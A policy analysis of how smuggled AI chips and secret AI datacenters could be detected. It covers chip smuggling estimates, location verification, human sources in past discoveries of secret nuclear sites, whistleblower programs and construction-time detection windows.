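| Estimate | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| ChinaTalk, 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
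| Epoch AI, 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The often repeated figure of over 450,000 smuggled chips fits Epoch AI's count of chips. It also happens to match ChinaTalk's count of H100-equivalents, and the two counts are easy to confuse.

The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took its resale model largely from CNAS. CNAS (2025) relied partly on 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' stated stocks implied about 100,000 H100s for sale, but CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Still, the allegations alone involve so many chips that hundreds of thousands have very likely been smuggled, unless the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases both collapse.

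Since January 2026, finding a restricted chip in China has also been weaker evidence of a crime, because a US rule (Federal Register, 2026) allows licensed sales of some AI chips there, up to half the quantity of the same product shipped to American customers.

### Prosecutions, seizures and mismatched statistics

US court cases over chip exports involve tricks similar to those Khan's suppliers used. In November 2025 the Justice Department announced charges against four people who had allegedly sent 400 of Nvidia's A100 chips to China through a Florida company called Janford Realtor. According to the department, the company had never taken part in a real estate deal. In December the department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty over at least $160 million of chips that they had exported or tried to export. In a related case, prosecutors alleged that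 workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. Epoch AI counts the 1,776 chips from the Hao Global case that are believed to have reached China.

Malaysia has seized shipments as well. It passed a comprehensive export control law in 2010, and in 2025 it began requiring permits for shipments of American AI chips. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reports that in June customs officers found 72 servers that the sender had declared as "computer components". Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports another seizure in October, of servers declared as electric components. Both shipments were bound for other places in Asia.

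Searches of shipping records have found only a small part of the estimated trade in restricted chips. C4ADS (2026) used Southeast Asian trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. At the prices in the Supermicro case, Epoch AI's 466,000 chips would be worth more than $10 billion, so C4ADS found roughly a tenth of one percent of the estimated trade by value. C4ADS counted only records that named the chips, and says its findings almost certainly understate the total.

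National trade statistics can give a larger figure, because buying these chips isn't illegal in China and importers there have little reason to hide them. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, a study by Juniewicz for Epoch AI, compares the two countries' records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 chips at the Supermicro prices.

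Part of a gap between two countries' trade records can have innocent causes. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) explain in *No Red Flags* that China records imports by the country where goods were made, while Taiwan records exports by the country it ships them to. An ordinary server made in Taiwan and sold through Malaysia therefore appears in China's figures as Taiwanese, but not in Taiwan's exports to China. China's reported server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China. The customs code covers ordinary servers as well as AI servers, and China can buy the ordinary ones freely.

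The three write for SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data on the chip industry. They call the public trade figures infallible, which is too strong given these problems. Their argument about price is better. The servers that reach China from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, much more than ordinary servers. They estimate this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. The high average price is good evidence that many of the servers contain AI chips, but investigators can't use it to identify which shipments to stop.

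### Checking where a chip is

The Bureau of Industry and Security gets its leads from trade and license data, intelligence, tips from companies, and visits to foreign buyers. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who had studied with two colleagues whether the chips themselves could also supply leads, through a technique called location verification. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require it.

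CSET researchers compared five methods: in-person inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software, and automatic geolocation. They asked whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only in-person inspections and ping-based verification, a type of geolocation, met all four criteria.

In ping-based verification, a trusted server sends a message to the chip and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, so the reply sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

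maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometers away, but not in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometers away. The chip has to sign its reply with a secret key, or another machine could answer for it. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that this method is less precise than GPS but much harder to fake.

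A quick reply can show that a chip is where it should be, but a slow reply is weak evidence that it has been moved. Signals in fiber travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, and network equipment adds delays, so a chip in the right place may still reply late. A chip that doesn't reply at all may be in China, in a warehouse or broken. The check therefore produces leads that an inspector has to follow up.

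CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different costs and amounts of smuggling, and in-person inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. The researchers still recommend inspections as a supplement and say that pings have serious limitations. Inspections have limits too. The Epoch AI study mentions a broker whose $120 million order was large enough to trigger a compulsory visit by Nvidia staff. The visit apparently didn't stop the smuggling, since the study counts the order as smuggled and leaves out attempts known to have failed.

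On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips must use Fleet Intelligence, its free monitoring software (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia says the software can verify where products are and which customer has them, and that the company will keep visiting customers' sites. Earlier in November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* described a narrower rule for providers in that region that wanted to become official Nvidia partners.

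The software monitored just over 100,000 chips when Nvidia made the announcement, about half a percent of the 20.2 million counted above. The new rule should increase that number and would make a gap like Megaspeed's hard to hide for long. It does less about a company like Janford Realtor, which buys chips only to resell them and has no datacenter to monitor. Governments would also want to check the results themselves, because Nvidia is monitoring its own customers and loses sales when it finds a problem.

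### Chips that never move

A Chinese company can use restricted chips without importing them. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune (2025) summarized. They planned to build AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian datacenters and take the models home. Customs records would not show this, and a location check would find every chip where it was supposed to be.

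Epoch AI's April 2026 smuggling estimate leaves out computing that Chinese customers rent outside China, because US rules generally permitted such rentals at the time. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reminded exporters in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that selling chips to a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company had required a license since 2023. That requirement did not cover renting chips.

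The November rule also covers rented computing. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using datacenters in third countries to get around the restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a license to supply advanced chips for datacenters that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. They also need one for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except to companies headquartered in the US.

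To enforce this, officials have to know who a cloud company's customers are. A customer can rent through a front company, much as Khan's buyers used front companies to order parts, but renting doesn't require shipping anything across a border under a false label. The evidence would be in the contracts, payments and usage logs of the cloud company, which has a commercial interest in keeping its customers.

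Nuclear plant operators also buy enrichment from foreign companies, but the enriched uranium has to come back in heavy cylinders that customs officers can stop and inspectors can weigh. By contrast, the engineers in Malaysia could have carried their finished models home on the same hard drives.

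## Human sources and the discovery of secret nuclear sites

Human sources revealed many secret nuclear sites. They included spies, defectors, a visiting professor and an exiled opposition group. Intelligence agencies rarely disclose where a first lead came from, since that could expose the source, so the order of events is uncertain even for well-known sites. Five cases have fairly full public records: Dimona in Israel, Iraq's enrichment plants, Natanz and Fordow in Iran, and Al Kibar in Syria.

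### Dimona

Israel began building a plutonium-producing reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert, in early 1958, with French help. The earliest American document known to mention the reactor records a conversation from late July 1960, according to *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015). An employee of an American company that had installed a small research reactor for Israel told embassy staff that French workers were building a 60-megawatt power reactor near the town of Beersheba. The employee had heard this from the Israeli director of an oil company. The tip was right about the region and the French role, but the reactor was not meant to generate electricity.

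Washington was slow to follow up. In October the State Department sent its embassies a list of questions, marked as routine. An Israeli official had told the American ambassador in September, on a helicopter flight nearby, that the site was a textile plant. American and British military attachés photographed it from the ground in the last months of 1960, and the pictures plainly show a reactor dome.

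Henry Gomberg, a nuclear engineer at the University of Michigan, visited Israel that November as a consultant. His Israeli hosts described the site as an agricultural experiment station, but one person let slip that a laboratory expected to work with gram quantities of plutonium. Gomberg told American officials that Israel was building a large secret reactor, and noticed that the reactor in the officials' photographs closely resembled a French plutonium reactor at Marcoule. The National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed* treats his testimony as the final proof. On December 8 the intelligence agencies concluded that making plutonium for weapons was at least one major purpose of the site.

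The agencies had missed several earlier leads. In April 1958 the head of Israel's atomic energy commission mentioned plans for an "experimental reactor", and American analysts assumed he meant the small one that the United States was supplying. In June 1959 Norway told an American official that it was selling Israel heavy water, which allows a reactor to run on natural uranium, but senior officials did not see the memorandum about it until December 1960. Analysts dismissed a mid-1959 report about the Negev site itself because it also contained false claims. An official review in January 1961 concluded that the agencies could have understood the project at least a year earlier from information they already had.

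Aerial photographs may have revealed the site first. Dino Brugioni, who worked at the CIA's photographic center, later said that U-2 spy planes had photographed the excavation in 1958. He said analysts judged the site to be probably nuclear, and that President Eisenhower saw the pictures but did not react. Cohen and Burr want government records to support such recollections. The 1961 review doesn't mention the U-2, but this is weak evidence against his account because a more secret version of the review may have existed.

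After the reactor at Dimona was found, nine American teams visited the site between 1961 and 1969, but none learned of the underground plant for extracting plutonium, according to Jewish Virtual Library. *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* (Burr and Cohen, 2024) describes an American report from December 1960 that correctly predicted such a plant. Later reports treated the question as unsettled until the late 1960s. The public first saw the inside of the plant in 1986, when a former technician, Mordechai Vanunu, gave photographs to the British *Sunday Times*.

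### Iraq's enrichment plants

After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to enriching uranium. Its main method was electromagnetic separation, in which a magnet bends a beam of uranium ions and the lighter ones follow a tighter curve. The United States had used the method during the Second World War and then abandoned it because it was slow and used a lot of electricity. Western analysts did not expect anyone to revive it.

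Iraq built its main enrichment plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, in the late 1980s. Satellites could photograph the buildings, but no analyst recognized their purpose, and the United States bombed the plant in 1991 without knowing what it was. When the bombing began that January, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list. Inspectors later found more than twenty sites that had been part of the nuclear program.

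An Iraqi engineer who defected to American forces after the war described the method in June 1991, so analysts knew what to look for in satellite images. They saw workers moving large metal discs, which turned out to be parts of the magnets. On June 28, IAEA inspectors followed a convoy carrying the equipment near Falluja and photographed it while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the program in July.

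The engineer was right about the method but overstated the amount. According to press reports at the time, he claimed that Iraq had made about 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Inspectors eventually concluded that the plants had produced only a kilogram or two, nearly all of it low-enriched.

Inspectors needed another defector to learn about other Iraqi weapons. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run the secret programs and fled to Jordan in August 1995. The UN had searched for the biological weapons program for years but could confirm it only after he defected, according to *Iraq and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Tenet, 2004), a speech by the director of the CIA. Iraq also admitted then that in 1990 it had started a crash project to build a bomb from reactor fuel that was under IAEA inspection.

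### Natanz

At a press conference in Washington on August 14, 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, named two secret nuclear sites, the enrichment complex at Natanz and a facility at Arak (National Defense University, 2012). Many people still credit the group with discovering Natanz.

The group correctly identified Natanz as a nuclear site but wrongly said that it would produce reactor fuel. David Albright and Corey Hinderstein of the Institute for Science and International Security used the group's information to locate the site and buy commercial satellite images. In *Iran Building Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities*, published in December, Albright and Hinderstein (2002) judged from the buildings and other sources that the site was more likely to be a gas centrifuge plant.

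American intelligence probably knew about the site before the press conference. Jeffrey Lewis's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (Arms Control Wonk, 2006) relies on the trade journalist Mark Hibbs, who reported in December 2002 that American analysts had suspected an enrichment plant there for about a year, based on satellite images and information about Iran's purchases. Hibbs also reported that the IAEA had received the site's exact coordinates in mid-2002 and had begun checking them against commercial images. Lewis thinks someone leaked the information to the opposition group, which then got the details wrong.

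In 2004 Tenet said it was "flat wrong" that the group's announcement had surprised the CIA. He had a reputation to defend, because David Kay, who had led the search for weapons in Iraq, had just accused the agency of being surprised by Iran's program, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Chief Saw No Imminent Threat in Iraq*. But Albright, who had no such motive, had said in a talk a few months earlier that intelligence agencies had known of some of the secret sites long before August 2002 (Washington Institute, *The Iranian Nuclear Threat and U.S. Policy (Part I)*, 2003). Hibbs's report also came out before the argument between Kay and Tenet.

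In 2025, Israeli officials anonymously gave a different account to ProPublica, an American investigative news outlet. They said that Israel's intelligence service, the Mossad, had discovered the plant in 2000 and tipped off the opposition group. The officials had reason to credit their own service. In both accounts, the group passed on what an intelligence agency already knew, but the agency differs.

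Neither account establishes whether the first lead came from a human source or a satellite image. Lewis points to Urs Tinner, a member of the Khan network whom the CIA had recruited. Tinner could have known that Iran was buying centrifuge equipment without knowing where the plant was. In that case, he would have told analysts to expect a plant, and satellite images would have shown them where to look.

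The group's later tips were less useful. Kerr's *Exiles and Iran Intel* cites an IAEA visit to an industrial complex in western Tehran that the group had called a secret nuclear site. Inspectors saw no work there that they could link directly to enrichment.

### Fordow

Once Natanz was under inspection, Iran could not easily use it to make weapons material in secret. American and allied agencies therefore expected a second, hidden plant and searched for one for years, according to the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009).

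In 2006 the CIA noticed that Iran had moved an anti-aircraft battery to a mountain near the city of Qom, according to TIME's *CIA Knew About Iran's Secret Nuclear Plant Long Before Disclosure* (2009). A Western official quoted in the Deccan Herald's *Why Iran confessed to secret nuke site* said that satellite images then showed extensive digging. The mountain was still one of several suspected sites, and some analysts thought it might be a decoy. Intelligence agencies did not reach high confidence that it was a nuclear site until 2009.

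Some of the evidence that convinced them is secret. An American official told the Los Angeles Times (2009) that confidence rose substantially when Iran began installing equipment to prepare for centrifuges. A security consultant in Paris told TIME that the Americans had also gathered information by breaking into Iranian computers. Officials refused to say how they first learned of the site, so the missile battery may not have been the first clue.

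The White House briefing's claim to have known of the plant for several years is too strong. Inter Press Service points out that a late 2007 American intelligence estimate implied there was no evidence of a secret enrichment site. The agencies could have been watching the mountain then without knowing what the site was for.

A person may have named the area much earlier. According to a column excerpted in HotAir's *How Iran went nuclear* (2013), former IAEA official Olli Heinonen said that a stranger walked into the agency's Vienna offices in the fall of 2003 and said Iran was building a copy of its enrichment plant underground near Qom.

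This story is hard to reconcile with some other evidence. *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date* (Brannan, 2009) found no construction in an image from June 2006. Iran told the IAEA that it had assigned the site to the nuclear program only in the second half of 2007, according to Arms Control Wonk (2009). But the Institute for Science and International Security later reported that documents Israeli agents stole from a Tehran warehouse in 2018 indicate that Iran had planned the plant in the early 2000s. The visitor could therefore have known about a plan, although Heinonen told the story publicly only after Fordow was famous.

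The same visitor described another secret site, a copy of the Arak facility for making plutonium. Nobody has confirmed that it existed. Iran may have dropped the idea, or the visitor may have been wrong.

### Al Kibar

Syria started building a reactor near the Euphrates in 2001. At a briefing in April 2008, seven months after Israel bombed the reactor, American officials described how they had found it. They said they had received reports of nuclear cooperation between Syria and North Korea over several years, and in 2005 had picked up signs of a joint project in the Deir ez-Zor region. Analysts searched satellite images of the region and found the large, plain building, but could not tell what it was.

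In spring 2007 Israel gave the Americans photographs taken inside the building and on the ground nearby, which settled the question by showing a reactor much like the one at Yongbyon. According to later press accounts, the Mossad had copied them from the computer of a Syrian official visiting Vienna. A former German defense official has instead credited an Iranian general who defected that February. Israel destroyed the building on September 6, 2007.

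Independent analysts found the site in commercial images only in October, after newspapers had reported the bombing. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor, though Syria's government at the time denied it. Nobody has publicly identified a reprocessing plant that could have extracted the plutonium.

### What came first

| Site | First clue on record | What images added | Start of building to identification | Still disputed |
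|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimona | Second-hand remark to diplomats, 1960 | Reactor dome, likeness to a French design | Almost 3 years | Whether U-2 photographs came first |
| Tarmiya | Defector, 1991 | Movement of magnet parts | Several years | How much earlier agencies could have known |
| Natanz | Unclear: images, purchases or an agent | Location and type of plant | 1 to 2 years | Who knew first, and who told the opposition group |
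| Fordow | Missile battery, 2006, or a visitor, 2003 | Digging, later equipment | Up to 3 years | Whether the 2003 tip described the same plant |
| Al Kibar | Reports of a joint project in the region | Location, but not purpose | About 6 years | Who supplied the decisive photographs |

Human sources clearly came first at Tarmiya and, judging by the documents released so far, at Dimona. The order at the other three sites is unclear because governments have kept the relevant sources secret. Even if the count were certain, two out of five would not support a general rule.

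None of the five sites is known to have been both found and correctly identified from overhead images alone. Natanz comes closest, but analysts also had information about purchases. At Tarmiya and Al Kibar, satellite images of the buildings existed for years before anyone outside understood what they showed. Analysts learned of Yongbyon's first known enrichment hall from the scientist whom North Korean officials had shown around.

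All five are also sites that somebody eventually found. A plant that stayed hidden, or that its owner quietly dismantled, can't appear in the table. If every secret site has the same chance p of being found, the number still hidden can be estimated from the number found:

hidden sites = found sites × (1 − p) / p

Five discovered sites would imply about half a hidden site on average if the chance of discovery were 90 percent, and 15 if it were 25 percent. We can't tell which figure is closer from these five cases, or from a longer list of discoveries, because the chance of discovery also depends on how many sites were never found.

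The dates have the same bias. Sites that analysts identified within three years may have been easier to find, so the table probably makes detection look faster than it is. When Fordow became public, Gerami and Acton (2009), in *What Else Is Iran Hiding?*, warned that it might not be Iran's only hidden site, because a centrifuge plant needs a supply of uranium to process.

Human sources can provide some evidence that a country has no other secret sites. Gary Samore, who worked on the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, has said that American negotiators were confident it would cover all of Iran's enrichment because the CIA had a thorough picture of the program. His account comes from a *New Yorker* report summarized by the Ukrainian site Hvylya, which also says that the CIA had recruited scientists inside the program. An informant at the center of a program can report that there is no second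 plant, which satellite images can never show. But informants can only vouch for what they have access to, and a government can keep one group of scientists from knowing what another is doing.

### False reports about Iraq

After the surprises of 1991, American agencies had good reason to listen to Iraqi defectors, but several of those they heard from before the 2003 invasion were wrong or lying.

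In December 2001 an Iraqi engineer, Adnan Ihsan Saeed al-Haideri, told the *New York Times* that Iraq had secret weapons facilities, some of them nuclear, in wells and villas and beneath a Baghdad hospital. The Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted the United States to overthrow Saddam Hussein, had arranged the interview. The White House cited al-Haideri in September 2002 in its case against Iraq. According to later press reports, he had already failed a CIA lie-detector test, and he could not point out any of the facilities when American officials took him back to Iraq after the invasion.

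Another Iraqi, known by the code name Curveball, told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in trucks. Satellite images showed a wall at the site blocking the route the trucks would have taken, which gave analysts a reason to doubt him, but some dismissed the wall as a temporary structure that Iraq had put up to deceive them. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim to the UN in February 2003, and in 2011 Curveball admitted he had made it up.

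Tenet's 2004 speech describes similar mistakes. One source, whom a foreign service considered reliable, said that Iraq was secretly developing a nuclear weapon and could finish one 18 to 24 months after getting fissile material. Tenet said that this and other reports strengthened the CIA's existing judgments. Analysts also overlooked a warning that another source they cited had invented some information.

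Reports like these were persuasive partly because they agreed with what the agencies already believed. Tenet asked whether having underestimated Iraq's nuclear program before 1991 had led analysts to overestimate it in 2002. The aluminum tubes and the defectors' stories also seemed to corroborate each other.

In 1995 the defector Hussein Kamel also told UN inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons after the 1991 war. This testimony could have been a corrective, but American officials seldom mentioned it in 2002, though they often cited his defection as evidence that Iraq hid weapons.

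A human source is most useful when someone can check the story quickly. Gomberg's account matched photographs of the reactor, and the Iraqi engineer's description in 1991 led inspectors to magnets. Inspectors who returned to Iraq in late 2002 found no sign of a revived nuclear program, but by then the American government was inclined to doubt the inspectors rather than the defectors.

### Who could reveal an AI project

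Many people who help build a large datacenter could talk about it. Several thousand people have worked on construction at Stargate Abilene. Equipment makers know where they delivered the chillers and transformers, the utility knows who wants the power, and neighbors notice the traffic and noise, as residents of Memphis noticed xAI's turbines. Most of these people would not know which company will use the chips or for what, but they could still reveal the location.

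Suppose each person who knows about a secret site has a small, independent chance q of telling an outsider during the project. The chance that at least one of n people talks is:

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q, the chance that any one witness reveals the project, is one in a thousand, the chance of a leak is more than 99 percent with 5,000 witnesses, 63 percent with 1,000, and 2 percent with 20. These numbers depend on the assumed q, which would be much lower in a state that imprisons people for talking. The calculation also assumes that people decide independently, but a single arrest can frighten everyone else.

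A leak also has to reach someone who takes it seriously. Hundreds of French and Israeli workers were involved at Dimona, and the agencies received at least one report about the site but discarded it. If an AI project were disguised as an ordinary commercial datacenter, its workers might make many true remarks about it that interest no one, because they would have nothing unusual to report.

### Whistleblowers and interviews

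Proposals for AI agreements rely on insiders partly because the methods need no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls whistleblower programs and interviews "likely to be effective" and notes that they have strong precedents. According to the paper, they should help verify many kinds of claims, including how a company develops its models and how many chips a factory makes. Satellites can't help much with either of these.

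*Verifying International Agreements on AI* is more cautious. It proposes six largely independent ways to verify that states follow rules on large-scale AI. Three of them depend on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. The paper rates the effectiveness of all three as unclear. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people can lie. But these methods could be ready sooner than the other three, which require secure chips or monitoring devices.

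The nuclear cases support the cautious rating. Programs with many participants, such as Iraq's, stayed secret for years, and the decisive defector came forward only after a war. Interviews have also been difficult. In early 2003 many Iraqi scientists refused to speak to inspectors without a witness or a tape recorder, which made them seem to be hiding something, although those who said that the nuclear program had ended were telling the truth.

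*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes how a whistleblower program could work. Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. He lists 28 ways to check whether anyone is doing forbidden AI research, and puts whistleblowers first among those for finding secret projects. Governments would offer anonymous reporting channels, and could offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. They could also pay for tips. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

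Rewards would also encourage false reports. Al-Haideri and Curveball both had something to gain from a dramatic story, and a rival company or government could plant an accusation. The SEC pays only after it has collected a penalty, which requires it to establish a violation. A reward program for AI violations could use the same rule, though an informant in a hostile country might be unwilling to wait that long.

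For interviews, Scher cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives inspectors the right to question staff at the sites they visit. A researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent abuse, but this oversight could also stop the researcher from admitting anything, as happened in Iraq. Scher suggests funding research into better lie detectors, but acknowledges that scientists have not shown that current ones are reliable for screening.

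### Research that needs few chips

Scher argues that AI research is harder to detect than past programs to develop weapons of mass destruction, because datacenters and chips are the only ingredients that take up much physical space and research needs relatively few chips. An earlier study that Scher cites found that the inventors of about half the new algorithms behind the leading language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had used fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Scher considers a cluster of eight effectively undetectable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets the limit for undeclared clusters at 16 chips.

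The comparison with AI depends on which part of a weapons program is considered. Enrichment plants and reactors are easier to find than a few servers, but a bomb design team also needs little space. Outsiders obtained Iran's weapons design records in bulk only after the 2018 theft, about 15 years after most of the work had stopped. AI research resembles bomb design in being hard to detect, while a large training run is closer to enrichment.

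Some research needs far more computing. Ideas that work well in small experiments often fail in larger ones, so developers have to test an improvement at scale to be sure of it. Eight chips may be enough to invent a method, but not to show that it would improve the strongest models. Scher concludes that this need for scale makes the most important research easier to detect.

The number of people who can do this work is also limited. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to advancing the most capable models, though the count ranges from thousands to tens of millions depending on the definition. Intelligence agencies could watch where the best-known researchers go and whether they stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that the Americans were probably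 working on a bomb. The same clue would be weaker in AI, because leading companies already keep much of their research secret.

Scher roughly guesses that outlawing such research would reduce the effort devoted to it to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level. If 30,000 researchers had worked on it before the ban, the remaining effort would equal the work of 300 to 3,000 people. A single group that large would probably include someone willing to talk, but the work could be split among many small teams whose members all believed in the project.

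Scher also expects AI systems to do much or all of this research by the time an agreement takes effect. This would leave fewer people who could become whistleblowers or answer inspectors' questions. But Scher notes that governments could monitor AI systems much more closely than they could monitor people, with fewer legal and moral objections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests designing AI systems to refuse to help break international agreements. But a government running a secret project would have a strong incentive to use a model without that restriction.

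## Construction time as the window for detection

An informant's tip or a satellite image is worth most while a site is still under construction. Clearing land, putting up walls and installing equipment take months or years, and for part of that time nobody outside knows about the work. The detection window is the time that remains:

detection window = (first operation − first visible groundwork) − delay before anyone notices

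```
groundwork        noticed                      first operation             result
|----- delay -----|----- detection window -----|----- production time -----|
```

The window closes when a site begins operating because outsiders then have fewer choices. According to the U.S. State Department's *Syria's clandestine nuclear program* (2008), a cable to American embassies, bombing Syria's reactor would have been much more problematic once it held radioactive material. Once a datacenter begins operating, its owner can start training a model. A second period then begins, which lasts until the site has produced enough material for a bomb or a finished model.

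### Natanz, Fordow and Al Kibar

In this table, "noticed" means publicly announced for the two Iranian sites. The public heard of Al Kibar only after Israel had bombed it, so for that site "noticed" means when American agencies concluded that the building was a reactor.

| Site | Groundwork | Noticed | First operation | Building time | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, pilot plant | 2001 | August 2002 | October 2003 | 22 to 33 months | 14 months |
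| Natanz, main plant | 2001 | August 2002 | February 2007 | 62 to 73 months | 54 months |
| Fordow | June 2006 to June 2007 | September 2009 | December 2011 | 54 to 66 months | 27 months |
| Al Kibar | 2001 | Spring 2007 | August 2007 at the earliest | 68 to 79 months | 2 to 5 months |

The Natanz construction and start-up dates come from Iran Watch's *Natanz*. If American agencies already suspected the site in late 2001, as Hibbs reported, their window for the pilot plant was about 22 months instead of 14. Diplomacy took up some of that time. According to the IAEA (2003), its director general had planned to visit Iran in October 2002 but did not arrive until February 21, 2003. By then the pilot plant held about 160 centrifuges but no uranium.

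Fordow's start date is harder to determine. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) describes commercial images that show construction between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. Brannan's *Satellite Imagery Narrows Qom Enrichment Facility Construction Start Date* compares images from 2000 to 2009, which show no tunnel entrances in February 2000, two covered ones in June 2004, and little change from then until 2006. Brannan later narrowed the start to the 12 months after June 10, 2006. Iran's stated date, the second half of 2007, is probably wrong, because an image from June 2007 already shows a lot of building material. Counted from the first tunnels, construction took nearly ten years, but Iran may have dug those tunnels for another purpose.

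The 27-month window at Fordow might have been shorter if the site had stayed secret, though nobody outside Iran knows by how much. When inspectors arrived in October 2009, construction was at an advanced stage but the plant had no centrifuges, and Iran said it would open in 2011. Iran first fed uranium into centrifuges there on December 14, 2011, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran still not cooperating with IAEA*.

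Al Kibar took the longest to build but had the shortest detection window. When American analysts searched the region in 2005 and 2006, the only good older picture they could find showed a building already complete on the outside, according to *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008). Syria had added a light roof and thin outer walls to hide a shape much like Yongbyon's. The last visible step was a pump house and pipeline for cooling water, finished in early August 2007. The officials thought only weeks to months of testing remained, and Israel bombed the site about a month later. The window would be 8 to 11 months if counted from the fall of 2006, when the Americans listed the building as an "enigmatic site" but did not yet know what it was.

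### How long datacenters take

For each large American site, Epoch AI records when visible work starts, when the first sign of operation appears, and when the whole facility reaches one gigawatt. Some of these dates are projections, and permits and images can lag behind events. According to GlobeSt, a property news site, Epoch estimates that these projects take between just over one year and about 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt. The first halls usually open well before then, so the time available to detect a site before any of it runs is shorter.

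The Federation of American Scientists puts the usual time from concept to commissioning at 18 to 30 months. This includes design and financing, which satellite imagery cannot show. Construction alone typically takes 12 to 18 months, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

Colossus, xAI's first Memphis datacenter, was built much faster. According to Epoch AI, xAI put it in a former appliance factory and reportedly finished it in 122 days, after being told it would take two years. It launched in August 2024, so work must have begun around April.

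| Datacenter | Work began | Owner announced it | First operation | Building time | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus, Memphis | About April 2024 | June 2024 | August 2024 | 4 months | About 2 months |
| Nebius, New Jersey, first 25 MW | About March 2025 | March 2025 | October 2025 | About 7 months | About 7 months |
| Ajman, UAE | By May 2024 | October 2024 | December 2026 (planned) | At least 31 months | 26 months |

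All three owners announced their projects, so the table doesn't show how long a secret one would go unnoticed. The delay at Behjatabad, the Iranian tunnel site, is a rough guide. Nearly a year passed there between the first clearing and the public reports. With the same delay, a datacenter that took 12 to 18 months to build would be noticed six months before completion at most, and possibly not until it was finished. A conversion as fast as Colossus would have been running for about eight months before anyone noticed. A gigawatt site that took 3.6 years would be noticed more than two and a half years before completion, and probably much earlier because of its size.

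### Ajman

Analysts can also use images to check an owner's stated schedule. In October 2024 Khazna, the largest datacenter builder in the Middle East and North Africa, announced a 100-megawatt site in Ajman, one of the United Arab Emirates. The Federation of American Scientists compared Khazna's statements with free images.

| Date | What the images show | What Khazna announced |
|---|---|---|
| May 3, 2024 | Two fenced construction yards, white storage units | Nothing yet |
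| October 14 and 15, 2024 | Outline of the site, disturbed ground | Work has begun, with operation due by the third quarter of 2025 |
| April 3 and 21, 2025 | Foundations unfinished, bare ground to the east | Steel structures are complete, with the first phase due in December 2026 |
| May 28 and June 10, 2025 | Pale material, probably concrete, going over a dark base layer | |
| August 22, 2025 | Steel frame nearly complete, eastern end still open | |
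| November 13, 2025 | Roof well advanced | |

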